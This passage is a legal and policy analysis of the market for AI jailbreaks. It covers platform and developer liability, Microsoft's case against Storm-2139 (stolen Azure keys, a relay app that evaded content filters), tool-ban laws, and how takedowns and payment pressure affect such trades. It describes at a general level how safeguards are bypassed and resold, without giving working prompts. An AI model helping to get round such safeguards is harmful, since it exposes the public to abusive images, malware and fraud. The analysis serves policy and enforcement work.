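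*Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't govern the Clean Air Act, where Congress set a should-know standard. Congress could put the same standard in a law on AI jailbreaks. But if that law didn't address suppliers of general services, courts might well borrow the reasoning in *Cox*, which would protect an ordinary web host but not one that advertised itself to jailbreak sellers.

The European Union gives warnings much more weight. Under its Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for others is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. It must give people an easy way to report content electronically. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The company must decide on each notice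 promptly and fairly, and must usually give its reasons to the person whose content it removes. It has no general duty to search for illegal content.

Online marketplaces, except those run by the smallest firms, must also collect traders' names, addresses and payment details before letting them sell to consumers, and make reasonable efforts to check that the information is reliable. A jailbreak seller could hardly meet these requirements while staying pseudonymous. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

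These rules apply only to content that is illegal under EU law or the law of a member state. If no such law bans selling a particular jailbreak, a notice about the listing does not oblige the platform to remove it. The European system also depends on people sending good notices. Companies that fear liability may remove lawful material, such as a researcher's account of a weakness the developer has already fixed.

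### Where AI services would fall

No court appears to have applied these rules to a company that hosts, supplies or takes payments for a jailbreak seller, but the eBay and EZ Lynk rulings allow some reasonable guesses about how one would.

A code host such as GitHub is the easiest case. If a user uploads a jailbreak script, the host stores it, lists it in search results and may recommend it to others, much as eBay does with a car part. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the host from civil claims, though the host could lose that protection if its staff helped the author get the script working. In the EU, the host would have to consider a proper notice that the script was illegal, and remove it if it was.

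A model repository is in much the same position if it only offers downloads. A model's parameters are data that someone else uploaded, so a court that treats software as information would probably treat them as information too. Letting visitors search for models labelled "uncensored" is a way of arranging other people's content, which Section 230 allows. Many of these models are free, so a ban on sales would not cover them. The repository would have a weaker defence if it also ran the models on its own computers and charged for the answers, because it would then be helping to produce the output.

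Messaging services such as Telegram carry adverts for jailbreaks and host the bots that some sellers use to deliver them. The adverts resemble eBay listings. The bots are more like EZ Lynk's cloud, but the case against EZ Lynk did not rest on hosting, and Judge Merchant regarded payment processing as neutral. To be liable, a messaging company would therefore have to do more than host a bot and handle its payments, for example by recruiting jailbreak sellers or helping them fix their products. In the EU, public channels can be subject to the duties for online platforms, while private messages generally are not.

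A company that rents model access to a wrapper service has the weakest claim to Section 230. When a customer of Kriminal.ai asks a question, the answer comes largely from Grok, so the company behind the model would struggle to argue that somebody else provided all of the information. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI output, but at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it does not protect text an AI system generates.

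Even if a company lost its Section 230 defence, the government would still have to show that it broke some law. An AI developer has done nothing like what EZ Lynk allegedly did if a customer breaches its terms and hides a bypass from it. The case against the developer would be much stronger if it had sought wrapper services as customers, or had kept an account open after learning what the account was for. A should-know standard might cover keeping the account open, and developers are unusually exposed to that standard because they receive every request.

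Lawmakers can also regulate an AI tool directly, regardless of who published what. Minnesota has banned technology that "nudifies" images of people, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge denied xAI's request to block the ban. The judge found that the state's interest in protecting the public from such images clearly outweighed the company's objections.

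Section 230 fits payment companies poorly, since moving money is not publishing, but they have another good defence. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a federal appeals court held that Visa was not liable for processing payments to websites that sold stolen photographs, even though the owner of the photographs had complained to it repeatedly. The court reasoned that the sites could have copied and displayed the pictures without Visa. *Cox* makes such claims even harder to win, at least in copyright. Payment companies are therefore more useful to investigators as sources of information than as defendants, because they normally have to check whom they are paying. If a seller takes only cryptocurrency, as some jailbreak sellers do, there may be no such company to ask.

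## Which laws already reach sellers and users of AI bypasses

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI image tools and reselling access to them. This is the fullest public case against jailbreak sellers so far. But Microsoft's claims depend mostly on the group's use of stolen accounts, and the law provides much less basis for action against a seller whose customers pay for their own accounts.

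### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through its Azure cloud service. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants had stolen the keys from several companies. They had also built an app, de3u, that let people who couldn't program request images, and a relay server that passed the requests to Azure with a stolen key. Microsoft alleges that they made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

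Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Members allegedly resold access and gave buyers detailed instructions. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers. It dropped its claims against another alleged member, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. An alleged provider in Austria and seven users remain anonymous in the complaint.

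Microsoft makes seven claims, and most of them would fail or shrink if the users had paid for their own accounts.

| Claim | Main facts alleged | If users had their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered Azure's computers without authorisation and cost Microsoft over $5,000 in a year | Probably fails |
| Copyright law, circumvention | They used stolen keys to get past access controls on Azure's software, and also got round its content filters | Only the content filters remain |
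| Copyright law, trafficking | They supplied tools designed mainly to get past Microsoft's access controls | Only the content filters remain |
| Trademark law | The images carried data naming Microsoft as their source | Survives, but has little to do with safeguards |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | They worked together to commit wire fraud and access-device fraud | Probably fails |
| Trespass to Microsoft's computers | They used the computers without permission | Much weaker |
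| Interference with contracts | They drained credit that customers had paid for | Fails |

The trademark claim looks weak for another reason: Microsoft's own service adds the data that names Microsoft.

The bypass takes up very little of the complaint. Microsoft says that de3u tried to stop Azure from rewriting risky requests and told users when Azure had refused one. But in the legal claims, Microsoft says directly in only one sentence that the defendants got around the content filters. It also sued three users for using stolen access, although as far as it could tell they had made nothing that its rules prohibit. Someone who made abusive images of celebrities from a paid account would have faced fewer of these claims, despite doing more harm.

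Microsoft wants the defendants' profits and compensation. For the copyright claims, it can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. It alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim, and that number would bring $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. Collecting from people in Iran or Vietnam would be harder. Microsoft argued that a Virginia court had jurisdiction over them because their web addresses depended on two companies based there and they had stored images on a server in the state.

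The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) identifies the judge as Michael Nachmanoff and reports that Microsoft got permission to seize a website. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) explains that the case was still under seal, so the defendants had no chance to object beforehand. To grant an injunction, a judge normally has to think the plaintiff is likely to win on at least one claim. The stolen keys were reason enough here, so the injunction is only weak support for the idea that bypassing a safeguard is illegal.

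No judgment or arrest appears to have followed. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions only the seizure of the group's web domains. Its entries on other groups report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any arrests or convictions in this case.

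### Laws that ban tools

The Clean Air Act bans supplying certain products based on what they do. Several copyright and hacking laws also ban tools, but they define the tools differently and often require more proof about the supplier.

| Law | Which tools | What the supplier must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Parts with a principal effect of defeating emission controls | Knew or should have known of the use |
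| Section 1201, US copyright law | Tools mainly designed to get past a control on access to a copyrighted work, with little other commercial use, or marketed for that purpose | Often nothing more in a civil case; wilfulness and a profit motive in a criminal one |
| US access-device and computer-fraud offences | Stolen or fake account codes, passwords and keys | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| Budapest Convention, article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences; passwords and access codes | Intent that someone use them for such an offence |
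| EU Directive 2013/40, article 7 | Much the same | Much the same |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | Intends a hacking offence or, when supplying, believes one is likely |

Congress passed **Section 1201** in 1998 to help copyright owners protect digital films, music and software. It is the closest match to the Clean Air Act because a civil plaintiff can often win by showing what a tool is for, without proving what the seller knew about particular customers.

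Video game companies have used section 1201 against people who sell cheats, and their cases are the best precedents for AI developers. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that MDY had violated section 1201 by selling a program that played World of Warcraft automatically and evaded the software Blizzard used to detect such programs. MDY's customers were paying players using their own accounts, so section 1201 can apply even when nobody has stolen access. Bungie, another game company, pursued the cheat seller AimJunkies over several years. TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reports that two awards still stand: $63,210 from a jury, and almost $4.4 million in damages and fees from a separate arbitration that included claims under section 1201.

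Section 1201 is difficult for AI developers to use because it protects access to copyrighted works. Blizzard's detection software guarded a game that Blizzard had already created, whereas a jailbroken model's answer does not exist until a customer asks for it, and US courts have held that copyright requires a human author. The developer could argue instead that its safeguards protect the model or the software around it, but a paying customer already has permission to use both. Microsoft argues that its content filters are themselves copyrighted works, though getting a request past a filter isn't obviously the same as gaining access to the filter.

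Courts also disagree about how closely a section 1201 claim must relate to copyright infringement. In a 2004 dispute over garage door openers, a different appeals court required a reasonable connection between the two, which a jailbreak seller would say is missing. The seller could also quote the US Copyright Office, which recommended against a section 1201 exemption that AI researchers requested in 2024, partly because it thought their problems came from AI companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201.

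**US hacking and fraud laws.** An API key counts as an "access device", much like a credit card number. Knowingly selling or using stolen access devices with intent to defraud is a crime if it brings in at least $1,000 within a year. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar ban on trafficking in passwords. These laws fit the trade in stolen API keys well, but they don't cover jailbreak prompts, because a prompt can't be used to log in to an account.

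The rest of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly concerns people who enter a computer without permission or go into parts of it that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in an official database. The Supreme Court decided that he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. A customer who jailbreaks a model from a paid account seems to be in the same position. The developer could argue that the forbidden answers are an off-limits area, but they are not stored files with restricted access.

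A developer can strengthen its case against a wrapper service by telling it to stop accessing the developer's systems. In 2016 an appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. An operator who returned under another name after such a letter would have trouble claiming permission.

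The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, including the United States. Article 6 requires them to criminalise tools for four kinds of offence: unauthorised access, interception, damage to data and disruption of computer systems. Countries can opt out of much of the article, but they must ban the sale of passwords and access codes. EU Directive 2013/40 applies similar rules within the EU and requires maximum sentences of at least two years.

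These laws can reach some jailbreak sellers even if the bypass itself is legal, because liability depends on the crime the customer goes on to commit. A chatbot built mainly to write malware and advertised to hackers could well count as a program designed for hacking offences. The case is harder if the chatbot also writes fiction or answers medical questions, because the seller will say that hacking is only one use among many, and a prosecutor has to prove otherwise.

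Prosecutors in the UK have an easier task because section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't require them to prove that a supplier wanted a hacking offence to happen. They need only prove that the supplier believed the product was likely to be used for one. The maximum sentence is two years. Under the Fraud Act 2006, the maximum is ten years for supplying an article, including a program or data, that the supplier knows was designed or adapted for fraud. The two laws cover a British seller who markets jailbreaks for phishing or malware, whether the product is a wrapper service or a text file.

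British law might go further, because the Computer Misuse Act also bans unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program, and a prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak impairs the safeguard. No court appears to have considered this argument. A judge would have good reason to resist it, since it would criminalise anyone who, against the developer's wishes, got a chatbot to swear.

The Clean Air Act is stricter than all these laws about both the product and the seller. If one of a tool's three important uses is unlawful, that use could be "a principal effect" under the Clean Air Act, but under section 1201 or the Budapest Convention the seller could argue that the tool was not *primarily* for that use. A seller who never asks what customers are doing can also be liable under the Act's should-know standard, whereas proving intent or belief requires evidence of what the seller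 was thinking.

### Bans on tools for making abusive images

Legislators have recently passed outright bans on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, and on AI tools that produce images of child sexual abuse. These laws are the closest thing to a ban on selling AI bypasses.

Since June 29, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in generating fake intimate images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets a maximum sentence of three years. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for that use, but they don't have to prove what the supplier privately intended. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who had not consented.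 The law is close to the Clean Air Act's should-know standard but tougher in one respect, because it moves part of the burden of proof to the defendant.

The Act defines "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers a jailbreak prompt even though the Act does not use the word "jailbreak". The new offence therefore appears to apply to somebody who sells a prompt as a way to make a mainstream image generator undress people, even if the seller supplies only text. This may be the first time that any country has criminalised selling a particular kind of jailbreak.

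Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply a tool for making child abuse images. The offence carries up to five years in prison. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. The published text still lists the section as not in force.

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers wanted this offence because offenders were altering ordinary AI models to produce abuse images and selling the altered models to other offenders at considerable profit. The law already banned the images but not the models. The factsheet says that the offence targets the people who alter models and will not criminalise AI developers. EPA made the same choice when it treated the aftermarket separately from the carmakers.

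The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company must not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Mayer Brown, 2026). The ban also covers organisations that use a system for that purpose. It applies from December 2, 2026. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes that systems already on sale get no exemption.

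The duty to take reasonable safety measures gives some AI safeguards a basis in EU law for the first time, a little as emission limits do for a truck's soot filter. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarizes the change, which firms that offer general-purpose image models need to take as seriously as the makers of nudification apps do. A business that removes the safeguards from an image model and rents it out in the EU would seem to break the rule, whatever it says about its purpose. Violations of the AI Act's bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rule doesn't address chatbots that write malware, and it is unclear what counts as "reasonable". Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the European Commission's existing guidelines on banned AI practices don't cover the newly banned ones.

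In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing fake intimate images but not the tools that make them. Minnesota goes further by banning the technology itself, and xAI has so far failed to block the ban. A 2025 California law extends liability to people who knowingly help sites that make or publish deepfake pornography. San Francisco's city attorney used an older law in 2024, suing the operators of 16 nudification websites largely under California's general law against unfair competition.

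Legislators could make these bans fairly precise because almost everybody agrees on what the tool must not produce. That agreement does not extend to everything AI safeguards block. No bill that would specifically ban selling jailbreaks appears to be before Congress, the UK Parliament or the EU's legislature.

### Which products the laws cover

The table shows how these laws probably apply to the trade's main products in the United States and Europe. Courts have considered hardly any of these questions.

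| Product | Seller | User |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or template | Usually nothing; UK offences if sold for hacking, fraud or fake intimate images | Breach of the developer's terms |
| Wrapper service using the operator's own account | Breach of contract; possibly section 1201; tool offences if sold for hacking or fraud | Usually nothing for the bypass alone |
| Stolen key or account | Access-device fraud, computer fraud and their European equivalents | The same offences, if the user knows about the theft |
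| Account resold by its real owner | Breach of contract; fraud if the owner lied to get it | Perhaps unauthorised access |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | Usually nothing if the licence allows the change; new image-tool bans in some places | Usually nothing; possession offence for child-abuse image tools once UK law takes effect |
| Fake | Ordinary fraud | Usually nothing, as the victim |

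The first big gap is the sale of a prompt to a paying customer who has an account and is entitled to send text to the model. The seller has never accessed the developer's computers and may never have agreed to its terms. In the United States, the developer could try to sue the seller for inducing customers to break their contracts, but it would have to find the seller, and damages from a $50 subscription would hardly cover the filing fee. Prosecutors could charge the seller with aiding a customer's crime, but they would have to prove that the crime happened and that the seller meant to help, which is hard when the seller sold the same template to hundreds of strangers.

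The gap in these laws is smaller in practice than their wording suggests, because many sellers advertise to criminals. A seller on the Exploit forum who promises better phishing emails gives prosecutors much of the evidence they need to prove intent, but someone who sells the same jailbreak text as a tool for "creative freedom" is much harder to prosecute.

The legal gap is wider for open-weight models. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache licence, which lets anybody modify them, including by removing the safeguards, and sell the result. A business that does this doesn't enter anyone else's computer or use anyone else's account, and it bypasses no access control because Alibaba gave the model away. Some other developers' licences forbid harmful uses, but only the developer can enforce a licence, and one that has lost no money has little reason to sue a volunteer on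 Hugging Face.

Outside the new image bans, almost every law in this section protects the AI developer, its customers or the victim of some later crime. A developer that consents to the removal of its safeguards therefore removes most of the legal obstacles too, even though the danger to the public is the same or greater. The Clean Air Act's tampering ban, by contrast, applies to a pickup owner even if Ford doesn't object, because Congress imposed it to protect other people.

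### What users risk

A vehicle owner who removes a soot filter breaks the law by doing so, but no general law prohibits jailbreaking a chatbot. Unless the account is stolen, the usual penalty for the jailbreak alone is that the developer closes the account.

Users are liable for what they do with a jailbroken model. Someone who sends a fraudulent email commits fraud even if a chatbot wrote it, and the prosecutor doesn't need to mention a jailbreak. In England and Wales, a user can now commit an offence before publishing or sending anything. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) describes a new crime of creating a fake intimate image without consent, or asking someone else to create one. It took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*. Ministers had been slow to bring it into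 force before a controversy over sexualised images made with Grok.

The EU's new ban is weaker against individuals. It applies to "deployers" of AI systems, which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour at home is probably outside the ban, though national criminal law may cover him.

There is a decent case for leaving most users alone. A jailbreak does no harm until somebody uses the answer, and many people try one out of curiosity or because a safeguard has wrongly blocked a reasonable request. Making jailbreaking itself an offence would punish many harmless people just to add a minor charge against fraudsters who already face serious ones. The case is weaker for the most dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, where waiting until somebody uses the answer could be disastrous. Terrorism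 and weapons laws cover some early preparation, but they depend on evidence of the person's purpose.

### Is selling a jailbreak free speech?

In the United States, anyone prosecuted for selling a jailbreak prompt would raise the First Amendment, with some justification. Many jailbreaks are plain English, and researchers publish them and journalists quote them to show that a safeguard fails. Charging money does not remove the protection, since newspapers and novelists charge too. Courts have also accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other.

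The government's best answer comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted films. An appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down under section 1201, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did when a computer ran it, not any idea it expressed. A jailbreak prompt also does something when a computer processes it, and the buyer can paste it in without reading it.

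However, if text loses protection because a machine will act on it, almost any instruction could soon lose it too, since people now run much of their software by typing ordinary sentences. A court might want a clearer line between a product that customers simply use and advice that they read and apply themselves. Templates sold in bulk would count as a product and a magazine article about weaknesses in chatbots as advice, but plenty of material would fall in between.

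The government could also argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that intentionally helps someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), relatives of murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. An appeals court let the case proceed after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. A seller who markets jailbreaks to fraudsters faces a similar risk. But a seller whose customers only break a chatbot's terms of service has not helped with a crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only deliberate help with unlawful acts. The Court did not settle whether a legislature can punish speech that leads only to civil violations.

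A law against selling jailbreaks is harder to defend because no law prohibits using them. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem because it also prohibits vehicle owners from tampering with emissions controls. A legislature could fix the problem by outlawing some uses of jailbreaks, or by punishing only sellers who intend or expect them to be used for a crime.

A ban on selling jailbreaks would burden speech less than a ban on publishing them, because people could still post them for free. The defence would then ask what the ban achieves if the same text is freely available, which is hard to answer for many prompts.

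The objection is much weaker for wrapper services. Their operators sell ongoing access to a tool and keep the bypass on their own servers, where customers may never see it. The government can regulate that business without stopping anyone from discussing how jailbreaks work. The law is less certain for open-weight models, because no court has clearly decided whether model weights count as expression. Legislators who want a ban to survive a court challenge would be wise to start with services and leave text-only jailbreaks to fraud and hacking laws.

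## What happens to a market after takedowns and seizures

When police or a company takes down a seller's website, customers can give up, wait for it to reopen or go to another seller. Researchers call the move to other sellers "displacement", and if enough customers move, the takedown does little for the public. The best measurements come from two older online trades, cyberattacks sold by subscription and illegal drugs sold on the dark web. For AI, Microsoft's seizure of a Storm-2139 website and the closure of WormGPT provide limited evidence.

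### Attack-for-hire websites

A "booter" is a website that customers pay, usually $10 to $20 a month, to flood a target with internet traffic until the target goes offline. Customers need almost no skill, and many are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters resemble wrapper services in that their operators hide their identities, claim to offer a legitimate testing tool and often resell attacks from a larger supplier. But outsiders can count a booter's attacks much more easily than a jailbroken chatbot's answers.

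In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of records from decoy computers set up to look like the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their attacks. They used the season and the long-term trend to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, looked for periods well below that number, and then checked what had happened just before. Some matches found this way can be coincidences, because arrests and court cases are so frequent that there is nearly always one shortly before a dip. However, the results differed between countries in ways that fit the events. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, then the biggest booter, attacks fell overall but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably in retaliation.

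*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to study a larger operation, in which the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters in December 2022 and another 13 addresses in May 2023.

| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
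| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | About 6 weeks |
| FBI seizes 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the figure for December 2022 is probably an upper limit. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 operation using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks connect to each other. It also found only a temporary fall.

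Of the 48 booters in the first wave of the later operation, 23 never came back. The other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, half within 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already reopened once, so the first wave had probably driven out the less committed operators.

Most of the sites that returned after the first wave used nearly the same address as before but had 80% to 90% fewer visits, a serious loss for an individual seller. Yet the total number of attacks recovered within weeks, so other booters or other methods must have made up the difference. The two biggest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

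### Adverts, listings and fake sites

HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed its booter section after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The closure reduced attacks for longer than any takedown or court case in Collier and colleagues' study. Buyers lost a place to find and compare booters, and a replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members before it closed too. Removing adverts works less well if sellers have another good place to advertise. Discord quickly banned many of the booters' channels, but the booters had far more subscribers on Telegram.

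A marketplace that blocks listings for delete tunes would also make sellers harder to find. This would probably affect vehicle owners who have never bought one the most, since repair shops that buy regularly already know the suppliers. Makers can also sell through their own websites or take orders on social media. In September 2025, two years after the government sued eBay, defeat devices were still easy to find online.

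Police can also use adverts. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show a warning to people in the UK who searched for booters. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. While it ran, attacks on UK targets stopped growing, though attacks on US targets continued to rise. Collier and colleagues think the warnings worked because many young customers believed that booters were more or less legal. The same approach would be awkward for jailbreaks because buying one is usually legal, so an honest warning would have to be about what the buyer does with it.

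During the 2022 operation, the NCA also ran fake booters that warned anyone who signed up. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, explains that the sites were also meant to make customers wonder whether police were running the next booter they tried. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in forum posts than researchers had seen five years earlier, though they could not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures.

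### Dark-web drug markets

In November 2014, police in the United States and Europe closed several drug markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets, three of which police had closed. They used customer reviews as a stand-in for sales. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices did not rise, although they should have if dealers were charging more for the extra risk.

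Few of the original dealers seem to have moved. Among those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on the two survivors after four weeks and 8% after twelve. Others may have changed their names, gone to smaller markets, or been missed because the data came from partial weekly copies of each site. But if most of these dealers did quit, others replaced them within about two months. Counting the sellers who disappear can therefore make a takedown look far more effective than it was.

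*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked 39 markets and found that the number of sellers fell by 627 after Operation Onymous. It fell by 910 after Evolution, the largest market, closed without a police operation. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closures reduced trade only temporarily, whether police or dishonest operators shut the market down. The most active users moved quickly, and 66% of those who moved went to the same market.

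Police can exploit the closure of one market if they control the market its users move to. In the summer of 2017, Dutch police secretly ran a market called Hansa for 27 days as part of Operation Bayonet. During that time the FBI closed a much larger market, AlphaBay, without announcing that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users fled to Hansa, where police had switched off the encryption of private messages and could read customers' addresses. Then the police closed Hansa and revealed the operation.

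van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at 220 sellers who joined another site, Dream Market, that July and August. Half had come from AlphaBay alone, 2% from Hansa alone and 8% had used both. The remaining 40% had no traceable history. The researchers suspect that some of these were established sellers who had given up their names, and with them reputations built over months or years, because they feared that police had identified them. About a third of the sellers with a known history had changed their username, their encryption key or both.

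This is suggestive evidence that the Hansa operation damaged trust in a way that ordinary closures do not. But Hansa was small, so few of its sellers could have moved regardless, and some of the sellers without a history were surely new to the trade. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) found that buyer and seller numbers fell after the operation. Buyers who dealt only directly with other users were less affected, but they were only 6% of buyers.

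The shock of a closure may also fade over time. When the later market Archetyp closed, users circulated instructions for shutting accounts and resetting their identities. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* argues that buyers and sellers now treat such closures as routine.

Distrust might be easier to spread among buyers of jailbreaks, who already deal with many fakes. A police force could run a convincing wrapper service for a few months and then reveal that it was behind it. The police would have to avoid entrapment and decide how to handle dangerous requests, since a service that refused them all would not fool customers for long.

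### Cutting off payment

For *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) reported 23 booters' payment accounts to PayPal, which investigated them and froze the money. The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three, and the share of time that PayPal was unavailable on these booters rose from about 20% to 63%. Seven of the booters closed. Others added Bitcoin, disguised their web addresses from PayPal or made customers ask for payment instructions. Having to ask put off people who wanted to buy with a few clicks.

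A leaked database shows how this pressure affected vDOS, a large booter. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years. Its income peaked at more than $42,000 a month in 2015 and fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). Attacks fell by 40%. When PayPal payments first dropped, by about $12,500 a month, Bitcoin payments rose by only about $6,400, and most customers who had relied on PayPal left. The loss continued for almost a year, whereas a seized booter could reopen in a day or two.

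Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable because it cost very little to run. It closed only after Israeli police arrested its two operators in September 2016.

Pressure on payment processors would hurt jailbreak sellers less if they already take only cryptocurrency, because customers who refuse to pay that way never signed up. It would do more damage to businesses that sell uncensored models openly and accept cards, but those sellers are also the most likely to be acting within the law.

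### Storm-2139 and WormGPT

Microsoft says that seizing a website "effectively" disrupted Storm-2139's ability to operate. After the seizure, members guessed at the identities of the unnamed defendants in channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and posted the names, personal details and some photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails, some apparently from members, that blamed other people in the group. One email accused several people of selling stolen keys and described a relay service with more than 3,500 users.

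Microsoft takes this as evidence of deterrence. The emails suggest that members stopped trusting each other, and they gave investigators unsolicited leads. But people can panic and keep selling, and Microsoft's account includes no figures for sales or misuse before and after the seizure. A count of the requests that reached Azure through the group's tools would be much better evidence, and Microsoft is well placed to produce one.

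WormGPT's creator closed the service in 2023, soon after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who ran it. The timing suggests but does not prove that exposure was enough to end the business. The closure had little effect on the wider trade, and other sellers reused the name.

The reuse of the name makes WormGPT look more resilient than it was. A booter that reopens under a similar address is usually the same business trying to keep its customers. The later WormGPTs seem to be different sellers using a famous name, which anyone can do because the original creator is unlikely to sue. The closure may therefore have stopped the original seller permanently while giving others free publicity.

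The Record reports that two of these products were advertised on BreachForums, a site that criminals have repeatedly revived after police takedowns. One, advertised in October 2024, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other, advertised in February 2025, used Grok. A researcher told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the second seller's hidden instructions and revoke its access, though the seller might regain it. Mistral cannot revoke access for a seller who runs Mixtral privately.

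### When takedowns make the trade unprofitable

Suppose a jailbreak seller has 40 subscribers paying $50 a month and almost no running costs, for a yearly profit of about $24,000. After a takedown, the seller is offline for two days, roughly as long as many booters were, and spends $200 on a new web address and hosting.

If every customer returns, a takedown costs the seller $200 for reopening and $133 in lost sales, or $333 in total. One takedown a year would take just over 1% of the seller's annual profit. Police would need about 72 takedowns a year, or one every five days, to wipe out that profit.

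The result changes if customers leave. Suppose 85% do, in line with the drop in visits to booters that reopened, and the seller then gains about six subscribers a month until it is back to 40. Recovery from a single takedown would take six months.

| Frequency of takedowns | Yearly profit if all customers return | Yearly profit if 85% leave each time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Once a year | $23,700 | $18,600 |
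| Every three months | $22,700 | $5,800 |
| Every month | $20,000 | Loss of $400 |

The second column of profits may be too low, because paying subscribers are probably more loyal than casual visitors, and a seller who keeps a Telegram channel can tell them the new address within minutes. Still, the comparison suggests that police should care more about whether customers can find the seller again than about how long the site stays offline.

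Monthly takedowns would also require police to work much faster than they have so far. The big booter operations came in December 2018, December 2022 and May 2023. At about one takedown a year, this seller would lose between 1% and 23% of the profit, which isn't enough reason to quit.

Pressure on payments, by contrast, reduces income every month. If it halved this seller's income, as it did vDOS's, the seller would still make $12,000 a year. Someone with a decent job might quit at that point, but someone with few other ways to earn money might continue.

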